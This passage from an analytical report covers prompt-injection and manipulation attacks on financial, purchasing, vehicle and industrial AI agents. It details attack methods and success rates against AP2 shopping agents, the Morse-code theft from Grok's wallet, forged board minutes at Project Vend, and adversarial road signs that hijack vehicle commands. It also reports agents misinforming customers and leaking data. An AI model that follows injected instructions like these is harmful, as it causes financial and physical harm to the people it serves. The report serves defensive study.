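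The layout of the connections also matters. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracked harmless marker text through groups of agents. With GPT-4.1 mini, between 96% and 100% of the markers survived when agents could contact each other directly. Survival fell to 78% in a branching tree and 50% where several chains of agents merged. Companies that connect agents directly to avoid losing useful information may also make it easier for an attacker's text to spread.

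## What can a compromised agent do with money?

An attacker who hijacks an agent that can make payments may need only one false payment request to cause a loss. The size of the loss depends on who has to approve the payment, what limits apply and whether anyone can reverse it.

### What financial agents do today

Agents can shop for consumers, match invoices with orders, trade shares and move cryptocurrency. Some have much more freedom to spend than others, and crypto services give them a lot of it. The crypto service Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and carries out transfers that users request in ordinary language. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that language-model agents also trade real capital, although the 15 designs it reviews are academic.

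Agents that shop and pay are at an earlier stage. In 2025, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common procedure for purchases by agents. In April 2026, Google added support for purchases made while the user is away. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own for *Beyond the Mandate*. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) judge in *FinVault* that security risks still hold back large-scale use of agents in banking and insurance.

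### How an agent payment is authorised

AP2 relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what the user has approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a Payment Mandate for how they are paying. When the user is present, a purchase works as follows.

1. The user asks the shopping agent for a product.
2. The agent reads merchants' listings and fills a cart.
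3. The chosen merchant signs the final cart, including the price.
4. The agent asks the credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, which payment methods are available, and picks one.
5. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no language model controls, shows the cart and the payment to the user. The user's approval produces the two signed mandates.
6. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
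7. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the cart it signed, and its payment processor collects the money.

Both mandates contain the same hash of the signed cart:

hash in Checkout Mandate = hash in Payment Mandate = H(signed cart)

Changing an item or a price would change the hash, so a thief can't attach the user's approval to a different purchase.

In autonomous mode, the user signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted payees. The agent signs the purchase with its own key, and the merchant and credential provider check that the purchase fits those limits.

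| Who checks | What they can confirm | What they can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | The final cart and payment look right | The listings the agent read and the products it rejected |
| Merchant | The approval matches the cart it signed | What the user originally asked for, beyond any signed limits |
| Credential provider and card network | The payment has valid approval and fits any signed limits | Why the agent chose this product |
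| Payment processor | The token belongs to this purchase | Why the agent chose this product |

Suppose a listing contains the false claim that the cheaper of two printers has been discontinued, so the agent puts the more expensive one in the cart. The merchant signs for a real product at its real price, the user approves what is on the screen, and every later check succeeds. The purchase goes wrong in step 2, before anyone signs anything. Only the user's review or a limit signed in advance could stop it, but a user who left the comparison to the agent has little reason to doubt the result.

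*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports that AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on signed limits to contain the damage. However, Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves those limits empty. The request for payment methods in step 4 also comes before any mandate exists, so no signed limit can cover it.

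### Attacks on shopping agents

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) was the first published red-teaming of AP2, but it covered only ten trials of a single shopping task. Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on Google's unmodified sample code, with fictional users and a malicious merchant who could write anything in their product listings.

| Attack | What the listing does | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
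| Credential lookup | Tells the agent to fetch another customer's payment methods as well | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Altered cart | Tells the agent to add an item, change a price or pay someone else | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Steered choice | Makes a false claim, such as that the cheaper product is discontinued | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

These rates reflect a persistent attacker targeting small, cheap models. The researchers reworded the first two attacks over three rounds, raising their success rates from 32% to 90% and from 14% to 56%, respectively. They ran those attacks against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample code's default model, and the third against its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The third attack's rate also measures how often the agent recommended the more expensive product, not how often it completed a purchase.

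Larger models were not reliably better at resisting the attack that steers an agent's choice. The attack succeeded 67.1% of the time on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.1% on GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% on Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the merchant or suggest another product. Like agent data injection, this attack gives the agent a false fact instead of a command.

Google's consumer assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when the researchers pasted their strongest version of the sentence into the chat, but the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it fetched the same sentence from a web page. The samples are small, but the difference is large, and shopping agents normally get their product information by fetching it.

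Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated all eight on their own test system. They also concluded that valid signatures don't show that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

### Tests of banking and trading agents

FinVault tests agents in 31 simulated financial workflows, including lending, insurance and payments. Each workflow has a database the agent can change, so an attack counts as successful only if it produces a forbidden result there, such as a fraudulent approval. Yang and colleagues defined 107 vulnerabilities based on real regulatory cases and tried eight attack techniques on each, for 856 attacks in total.

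| Model | Success, all attacks | Success, payment attacks | Vulnerabilities that at least one technique exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 34.8% | 71.0% |
| Gemini Flash preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 26.2% |

The last column is more relevant to a bank, because a criminal who fails with one technique can try another. The payment column is based on only 112 attacks per model. Most of the techniques, such as posing as an official or making an emotional appeal, are things a dishonest customer might type. FinVault is therefore better evidence about direct attacks than about instructions hidden in invoices. Newer models may also perform better than those tested.

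Trading agents depend on news that anyone can fake. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) identifies social media as the input most open to attackers.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one October's prices for about 100 US shares to agents that each started with $5,000. An agent free to choose its own tools gained 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when the researchers replaced the real news with fake news. It therefore made about $317 less profit with fake news than with real news.

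An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps gained 5.83% with the fake news, which Yan and colleagues describe as close to its normal result. It never put more than 19% of its money in one share. The freer agent put up to 77% in one share, but it put in up to 80% with real news, so the fake news did not cause that concentration. The test covers a single month and leaves out trading fees. It also measures only the owner's return, whereas an attacker might profit by getting many agents to buy a share the attacker already holds.

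### Web pages that ask agents for money

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), the security company Zscaler described a web page written to make agents pay. The page was disguised as documentation for a software package. Outside the visible area, the attacker had placed text claiming that agents needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. The page offered a card payment link and a way to send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. It showed the same payment options to human visitors.

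Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and no real money behind it, then ran the agent on 26 models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. The page is good evidence that someone is trying to take money from agents, but not that any agent in real use has paid.

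### A theft from an agent's wallet

A theft in May 2026 is much better documented. Bankr had created a wallet for the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs how an attacker emptied the wallet of DRB, a cryptocurrency.

1. The attacker gave the wallet a digital membership token, which reportedly widened its right to make transfers.
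2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded the message and published the result, a plain request to Bankr's bot to send the tokens.
4. The bot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker.

CryptoSlate values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts them at nearly $174,000. Bankr reported the transfer, and Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* identifies it in the public transaction record. The loss is therefore well established, but the exact wording of the attack is less certain because the attacker deleted the post before reporters could examine it.

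Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds had been returned. If the total was worth $174,000, about $35,000 was still missing. An earlier version of Bankr had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left out the block when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger one.

### Which payments can someone reverse?

With a card payment, the merchant's side collects the money, and the customer's bank can dispute the charge and recover the money under the card network's rules. The first version of AP2 concentrated on payments of this kind. However, a reversal may shift the loss to an honest merchant who has already shipped the goods.

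After a fraudulent bank transfer, the payer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the thief may already have emptied the account. A cryptocurrency transfer usually has no bank that could reverse it. Bankr recovered most of the stolen DRB only because the tokens came back, and companies should not count on that happening.

### How limits cap a loss

Spending limits reduce the loss even when a payment is final. Suppose a hijacked agent makes *n* payments before someone stops it, over *d* calendar days. If the limits are *L* per payment and *D* per day, then

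maximum loss = the smaller of *n* × *L* and *d* × *D*

The table takes the earlier example of one $500 payment a minute and adds a limit of $5,000 per day.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Payment limit only | Both limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 8 hours within one day | $240,000 | $5,000 |
| 8 hours across midnight | $240,000 | $10,000 |
| 30 full days | $21,600,000 | $150,000 |

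A daily limit helps most when nobody notices the attack quickly. It should cover the company as a whole, because 20 hijacked agents with separate $5,000 limits could still lose $100,000 a day.

A party outside the agent also has to track its total spending. AP2 forbids a shopping agent from reusing the user's advance approval for several purchases, but a hijacked agent might break that rule. Aviv and colleagues therefore expect the parties that verify mandates to enforce single use and any limit on total spending.

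Limits on amounts do little to stop small frauds such as the $3 licence key. A list of permitted payees would block that payment, but it would add work whenever the agent needs a new supplier. Louck and colleagues tested both kinds of limit on records of successful attacks. The payee list rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated ones. But all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item got through because the total had not changed.

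They also tested asking the user to confirm whenever a cheaper product met the request. This flagged all 68 steered purchases. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product that stated no budget, but none of the eight that stated one. Setting a budget in advance therefore spares the user unnecessary questions, though an attacker can still steer the agent to a more expensive product within that budget.

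Rules can also protect the wallet. *LivePI* (2026) tested prompt injection on agents, including some with crypto wallets. In these tests, rules that reviewed or blocked risky actions reduced successful attacks to 0%. The rules rarely interrupted ordinary tasks, but they didn't cover many of the tools used in those tasks.

### Fraud monitoring and liability

Banks look for payments that don't fit a customer's habits, such as a transfer to a new payee at an odd hour from an unfamiliar device. Agents weaken some of these signals, because a hijacked purchasing agent uses its normal credentials and machine, and may often pay suppliers overnight.

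False alarms are also a problem when fraud is rare. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a monitoring system catches 90% of frauds but wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. For every 10,000 payments, it would catch 0.9 frauds on average and raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. If a payment can't be reversed, the bank has to investigate before sending the money, so each false alarm delays a genuine payment to a supplier.

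Nobody has clearly settled who pays when monitoring fails. The signed mandates and receipts in AP2 can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves the rules for resolving it to others. EU payment law generally requires banks to refund payments the customer did not authorise. If an agent was deceived into paying, the bank could argue that the customer authorised the agent and that the signature is genuine. The customer could reply that they never agreed to the purchase. The agent's provider may have excluded liability for such losses in its contract.

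The Bankr theft shows how unclear responsibility can be. Bankr's developer said that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet, and that staff at Bankr and xAI did not. A company that gives an agent access to money should agree in advance who bears such a loss. It should also keep a record of what the agent read, because a mandate records what the agent bought but not why.

### What supervisors ask of financial firms

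The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms, investment firms and many crypto companies. It covers these firms' computer systems, including AI agents, though it doesn't single agents out. Firms must know which systems they depend on, control access to them, watch for unusual activity, test their defences and report major incidents to their supervisor. They must also keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers, and they remain responsible when a supplier fails. A bank that builds a payment agent on another company's model therefore can't pass its DORA duties to that company. In the purchasing example, DORA applies to the manufacturer's bank but not to the manufacturer.

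The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but would not normally include an agent that only pays invoices. Yang and colleagues are therefore too broad when they write that the Act and US guidance on financial models both classify financial AI systems as high-risk.

Supervisors also worry that many firms' trading systems could react to the same news in the same way. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together national authorities, named such correlation as a possible risk from AI, but noted that authorities lack the data to monitor AI use well. This is a reason to watch for correlated trading, but it isn't enough to predict a crash.

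*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulates a market of 400 agents, in which one fake headline caused a crash in every run. The result depends on how the simulated agents make decisions, so it can't show how likely a real crash is. The review's inspection of published code is more useful to a trading firm. Seven of the 15 designs had released code, and none of the seven used controls outside the language model to enforce a stop-loss (a rule that sells a holding once its losses reach a set level) or limit the size of a holding. A firm that copied one of these designs would have to add those controls itself.

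## What can go wrong when agents run purchasing, warehouses and vehicles?

A false line in a specification sheet can go unnoticed until the goods arrive or a part fails, whereas a false payment usually shows up in the accounts within days. Logistics (buying, storing and moving goods) exposes agents to such errors because most of its decisions rely on documents that other companies wrote. One order of bearings may involve the maker's datasheet, a distributor's quote and the carrier's manifest. Several programs then act on these documents in sequence, each using the previous one's output, and few go back to the original file.

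### Injection through supplier documents

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) used six tasks to test prompt injection on models that turn industrial paperwork into compliance documents, the records that show whether a product meets the rules.

| Source document | What the model produces | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product datasheet | Standard record for a digital product passport, which the EU will soon require for most goods | 70.4% |
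| Inspector's notes and defect codes | Quality-control report | 70.4% |
| Supplier's safety data sheet | Summary of chemical hazards | 64.0% |
| Sensor logs and technicians' notes | Maintenance work order | 64.0% |
| Supplier's quote | Record of whether the offer meets requirements | 62.8% |
| Shipping manifest | Customs code and warnings about restricted substances | 59.0% |

Real documents of this kind are often confidential, so the researchers had each of the five models write one document per task from a template, then corrected the results by hand. They tested two methods of attack. The passive method, hiding an instruction at a random place in the source document, succeeded 57.0% of the time. The active method, adding the instruction to the end of the prompt, succeeded 73.2% of the time. A supplier that controls only its own file can use only the passive method, so 57.0% is the more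 relevant figure for the purchasing agent.

Overall, 1,953 of 3,000 attacks succeeded, or 65.1%, but the models differed enormously. Three small models with public weights, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, followed between 83.8% and 89.7% of the injections. GPT-4o followed 55.8% and Claude Sonnet 10.7%. The table shows how the two commercial models responded to each type of injection. (The suppression rate for GPT-4o is calculated from the model's overall average.)

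| What the injected text asks for | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override: drop the original instructions and do something else | 30% | 0% |
| Suppress: leave out required information | about 63% | 5% |
| Falsify: replace a true value with a false one | 100% | 45% |
| Break the schema: use a different layout from the required one | 46% | 1% |
| Exfiltrate: reveal information that should stay out of the output | 40% | 2% |

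Falsification was the most successful type of attack in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance. This is probably because it looks like ordinary business. Suppliers do send corrections to their own datasheets, whereas a line telling the model to ignore its instructions is suspicious. Suppression's success rate varied much more, from 27% in maintenance to 78% in quality control, where the missing information might be about a defect.

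Claude Sonnet sometimes detected an attack and reported it. In one procurement test, it flagged an instruction in the document to change the price to one cent, and it recorded the real total of $11,040. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number seemed out of place, but leaked the number by repeating it in the warning.

These results have several weaknesses. A program counted an attack as successful if the output contained a marker text, so it might have counted some warnings that quoted a false value. That would make the 45% for Claude Sonnet too high. The paper calls that model Claude 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 5 in another. It reports 3,000 trials, but the design it describes, with three wordings of each attack, would produce 4,500. These problems are unlikely to explain the large gap between the small models and Claude Sonnet, but they make the exact rates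 less certain.

The researchers also did not check whether the models' output was correct without an attack. They cite an earlier system by Xia and colleagues that converted datasheets into standard records with an effective rate of only 62% to 79%. If untampered documents often produce faulty records, staff may mistake a planted error for an ordinary conversion error.

### One false specification, from file to production line

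Watson and colleagues argue that a false record can affect later decisions, but they did not measure this effect. An invented example shows how it could happen.

Suppose the manufacturer needs 200 bearings for a drying oven that runs at 150°C. A distributor's datasheet correctly gives one bearing's temperature limit as 120°C, but someone has added a note in tiny print saying that the table is out of date and the limit should be recorded as 180°C. The purchasing agent copies 180°C into the parts database. When it later searches the database for bearings that can withstand at least 150°C, this one is the cheapest that qualifies, so the agent orders it.

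The bearings arrive three weeks later, and a clerk confirms that the part number and quantity match the order. If a quality-control agent checks the bearings' rating against the database, it finds the same 180°C, because its reference came from the poisoned file. The invoice also matches, so the company pays it. The bearings go into the oven, and some weeks later they fail and stop the line. If the purchasing agent had been ordering every week, it would have bought several more batches by then.

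The later checks all compared one copy of the false value with another. Someone could have caught the error by reading the bearing maker's own datasheet or testing a bearing in an oven. But most companies automate such work to avoid repeating it by hand.

A dishonest distributor could also have typed 180°C into the table without using injection. Injection is more useful to an attacker who wants the document to look correct to a human reader. It also lets the attacker influence text that the supplier would not normally write, such as the buyer's hazard summary or comparison of offers.

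### Project Vend: talking an agent into bad deals

People can also mislead a purchasing agent by talking to it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

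Claudius's customers, who were Anthropic staff, persuaded it to issue many discount codes and to give away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it offered them again within days. It lost the most money by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It did refuse requests for dangerous goods.

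Claudius made some of its mistakes without being manipulated. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. The shop largely stopped making weekly losses. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model.

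The newer models were still easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. Claudius believed this, mistook the vote on a name for an election, and announced that a human employee now ran the business. Throughout this phase, the agent lacked access to a payment interface, so a human had to take part in every purchase.

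### Forged board papers at a newspaper

Anthropic then let outsiders negotiate with Claudius. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how nearly 70 journalists did so over three weeks. The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, at first refused to buy a PlayStation. One reporter then spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced two hours of free goods. A colleague cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging altogether. Claudius also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and wine, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

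These losses occurred even though a journalist had to approve each purchase at that stage. But she was testing the agent and had little reason to protect its money.

The second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5, could place orders of up to $80 by itself, and another agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it. A reporter showed forged board minutes to the agents. The minutes suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash that the minutes looked fabricated, and Cash demanded confirmation from named staff. After the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the minutes, and everything became free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversation had filled the context and made the agent lose track of its priorities. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than its public products.

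The agents had already recognized that they should check with a board member. A program that blocked price changes without a board member's confirmation would have kept blocking them however long the conversation lasted.

### What a small shop can show about freight

Project Vend is good evidence that persistence and forged documents can sway an agent that handles stock and money, and that adding a second agent that runs on the same model may not help. It gives no success rate because nobody counted the failed attempts. The customers were also unusual in that they could message the agent all day and risked no punishment, and many of them were trying to make it fail. A freight company deals with fewer strangers at a time and may hold contracts with them, but it could lose a truckload of goods to one successful fraud.

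Andon Labs has since opened a real shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. By September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to a report relayed by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This is some evidence about the agent's business sense but little about its security, because a shop can fail without anyone deceiving its manager.

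No logistics firm appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker hijacked one of its AI agents. The confirmed crimes target people and ordinary software. Jalopnik's *Cargo Freight Thieves Are Embracing AI To Target An Already-Struggling Supply Chain* describes criminals who pose as carriers, present documents forged with the help of AI tools, and drive away with the goods. Truck News' *Freight fraud evolving as criminals leverage AI, phishing tools* reports that thieves also steal logins and send messages from a company's real accounts. An agent that books carriers would also struggle to recognize these messages as fraudulent, because the sender's address is genuine.

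Fox News' *Major US shipping platform left customer data wide open to hackers* reports that Bluvoyix, which hundreds of companies use to manage shipments, returned sensitive data without a login and let outsiders create administrator accounts. Its maker has fixed these flaws. An agent connected to a platform with such flaws would treat whatever an intruder entered there as genuine.

### How a printed sign can steer a machine

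Some experimental robots, drones and cars use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. One part of the model, *V*, converts the camera image into vectors, and another, *T*, does the same with the written instructions. A language model, *L*, then produces its answer from both:

output = *L*(*V*(image), *T*(instructions))

If the image includes a sign, the vectors can represent what the sign says as well as its shape and colour. A delivery robot needs this ability to read a notice that a corridor is closed. But the model has no built-in way to tell whether the person who put up the notice had the authority to direct the robot. An attacker can therefore use a sign to deliver an indirect prompt injection through the robot's camera.

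Researchers first studied such signs as a way to make models misidentify objects. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which examines household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text in the scene reduced accuracy by an average of 26%. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) instead used signs to change the commands that a model gives to a vehicle. CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI"; embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.

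The attacker in CHAI cannot touch the vehicle or its software but can display a sign, knows the model's standing instructions and can practise on the same model. The attack has two stages. First, another language model proposes short phrases, sees which ones fail and suggests better ones. A search program then tries combinations of phrase and colours. Given *n* practice images, it looks for the sign *s* that maximises

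number of images *i* for which model(instructions, image *i* + *s*) = the attacker's command

Because the same sign has to work on many images, the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the camera will see.

Burbano and colleagues digitally added signs to images for three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a car had to decide what to do at a crossing, and a police drone had to find a particular patrol car. The table gives the share of images, all unseen during the search, for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. InternVL is a smaller model with public weights.

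| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL gave the dangerous answer a third of the time with no sign present, so its lower rates with a sign do not make it the safer model for driving. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but was easier to manipulate with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text.

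In a flight simulator, a drone always landed on the clear roof when it was not under attack. When researchers put a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

### The test on a physical vehicle

The researchers also printed their signs and tested them on a small robotic car with a front camera. Another robotic vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o's command was to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. The researchers evaluated the models on photographs they took under different lighting and from different positions, so these rates seem to count dangerous commands rather than collisions.

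In one test, GPT-4o's explanation identified both the obstacle and the risk of a crash. The model still directed the car to proceed because it treated the sign as evidence that the way was safe. Better obstacle recognition would not have prevented that decision.

The sign's wording and colours greatly affected how often the attack succeeded. In the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, even in optimised colours. Well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% in optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by would understand.

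An attacker may want only to cause delay. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for longer before the robot acts. In a warehouse, one slow robot in a narrow aisle could hold up those behind it.

Making robots ignore all text would block these attacks but also remove a useful ability. Burbano and colleagues point out that autonomous cars already struggle with road workers who hold up signs. Accepting instructions only from approved people is impractical on a public street, where no one can list in advance everyone the vehicle will need to obey. It is more practical in a private warehouse, where the owner knows who works there and can decide which signs the robots should follow.

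### Which vehicles are exposed?

The attack works only if the model can understand a written command and its output affects how the vehicle moves. A vision system that only detects lanes and obstacles cannot follow a command written on a sign, though other visual tricks can mislead it. A vehicle that uses a vision-language model only to read parcel labels might record a false address, but the sign could not make it accelerate.

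Burbano and colleagues say that several commercial drone controllers and some commercial autonomous vehicles allow owners to run such models. They don't establish how many vehicles in service use one for control, so the experiments cannot show what share of today's cars, drones or warehouse robots is at risk. They tested general-purpose models from 2024, but a manufacturer might use a newer model that it has trained for driving. Burbano and colleagues expect that such training alone would not remove the weakness, but they did not test this.

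The risk also depends on what can overrule the model. In the robotic-car test, the model's command decided whether the car moved. If the manufacturer's automated forklift had a separate laser scanner that cut the power whenever something blocked the forklift's path, a sign could still send the forklift to the wrong aisle but could not make it drive into a person the scanner had detected.

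## What can go wrong when agents are used in power, water and factories?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes such as pumps, turbines and production lines. In the manufacturer's drying oven, for example, a sensor measures the temperature. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares it with the setpoint, the temperature the operator has chosen, and turns the heaters up or down. An attacker who changes the setpoint changes the oven's temperature, which can ruin the goods or injure people nearby.

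### How a plant differs from an office

Physical safety comes first in OT, where the usual response to a cyberattack can itself be dangerous. An office can disconnect an infected computer at once and accept a day without email, but a water company that suddenly stops a pump may burst a pipe or cut off a hospital's water.

Timing is also stricter. A PLC repeats a short cycle of reading its sensors, calculating and sending commands. If the oven's PLC needs a new command every 100 milliseconds and a language model takes two seconds to answer, the PLC will run 20 cycles before the answer arrives.

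Much of the equipment is old. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, a 2026 review by Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, notes that engineers designed many industrial control systems for isolated networks, without encryption or strong login checks. Some devices accept commands without a password. Installing a patch often requires halting production, so operators delay or skip it. The manufacturer has about a 1% chance (4 ÷ 365) of installing a patch in time if it updates the oven's PLC only at a yearly shutdown and attacks begin four days after the patch's release, as in the earlier example.

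### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts its equipment and networks into levels, from the machinery up to the business offices. In December 2025, nine cyber agencies from seven countries mapped AI onto these levels in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance distinguishes language models from predictive models, which learn from past measurements to forecast a value or flag an anomaly.

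| Level | What it contains | Example at the manufacturer | AI use in the guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and machinery | Temperature sensor, heaters | Supplies data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The oven's PLC | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or help keep a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The oven's control screen | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
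| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Production planning, store of past readings | Predictive maintenance, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, purchasing, work orders | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analysis of exported plant data |

The table helps to locate the risks. False temperature readings can mislead either a language model or a predictive model that reads only temperatures, but only the language model can follow an instruction hidden in a report. The table includes potential uses as well as established ones, so it doesn't show how many plants use AI at each level.

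The levels are also not fully separate. CISA and its partners report that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. That connection can give an attacker a way in that avoids the business network.

### From a maintenance report to an overheated oven

Suppose the manufacturer has a maintenance assistant, a language-model agent on the business network that reads contractors' reports and drafts work orders. The oven normally runs at 150°C. An attacker breaks into a contractor's mailbox and adds a line in tiny print to a genuine report, claiming that the oven's new sensor reads 70°C too high and that staff must raise the setpoint to 220°C to compensate.

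| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Business network | The report arrives from the contractor's real address | Very little, since the file contains no malware |
| 2. Assistant | It drafts a work order for a setpoint of 220°C | The model may question the claim |
| 3. Engineer | She approves the order | She could check the oven's manual or measure the temperature herself |
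| 4. Control screen | A technician types in 220°C | The system could refuse any setpoint above 170°C |
| 5. PLC | It turns up the heaters | An interlock could switch them off at 175°C |
| 6. Oven | The temperature keeps rising | An independent safety system could cut the power at 185°C |

An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks an action or stops a machine when a condition is unsafe. An independent safety system does a similar job with its own sensor, controller and switch, so it still works if the PLC fails or comes under an attacker's control.

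The safeguards in steps 4 to 6 work even if nobody notices the deception, but they only enforce limits. If the attacker had requested 165°C, no limit would have stopped the change, and the oven might have spoiled every batch until someone found out why. A false work order could also target the safety system, for instance by telling a technician to disconnect its sensor for calibration. That would remove the last safeguard without the attacker reaching the plant's network.

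The attack becomes much easier if the agent can write directly to the PLC. It skips steps 3 and 4, so the two people who might have objected are no longer involved, and the change takes seconds. The setpoint limit still helps if the PLC enforces it, but not if it exists only on the technician's screen.

An agent that can also rewrite the PLC's program could delete the interlock, leaving only the independent safety system, so the agent must have no access to that system. Attackers have targeted such systems without AI, as in the Triton malware attack that Chigullapally and colleagues cite. PLC programs written with language models can also fail when nobody is attacking. In one project in their review, formal verification (mathematical checking of code) raised the share of these programs that succeeded from 50% to 72%, so more than a quarter still failed.

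### Falsified sensor data

An attacker can also falsify sensor readings without tampering with the agent or the PLC. Suppose a model predicts bearing failures from vibration readings. An attacker who controls the device that forwards the readings could replay last month's, when the bearing was healthy. Even a model working correctly would then classify the worn bearing as healthy and give no warning before it failed. The attacker could instead send false signs of wear and cause a needless shutdown.

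Data poisoning, in which false readings enter the training data, does longer-lasting damage because the model learns the wrong pattern of normal operation. Predictive models also lose accuracy when a plant changes its materials or processes, so engineers may mistake the effects of an attack for this ordinary drift.

Plants can check measurements against each other. Suppose a pipe carries 100 litres a minute and splits into branches carrying 60 and 40. If an attacker changes the first branch's reading to 80, the branches add up to 120, which doesn't match the main pipe's reading of 100. If the attacker also changes the main pipe's reading to 120, the readings agree and this check misses the tampering.

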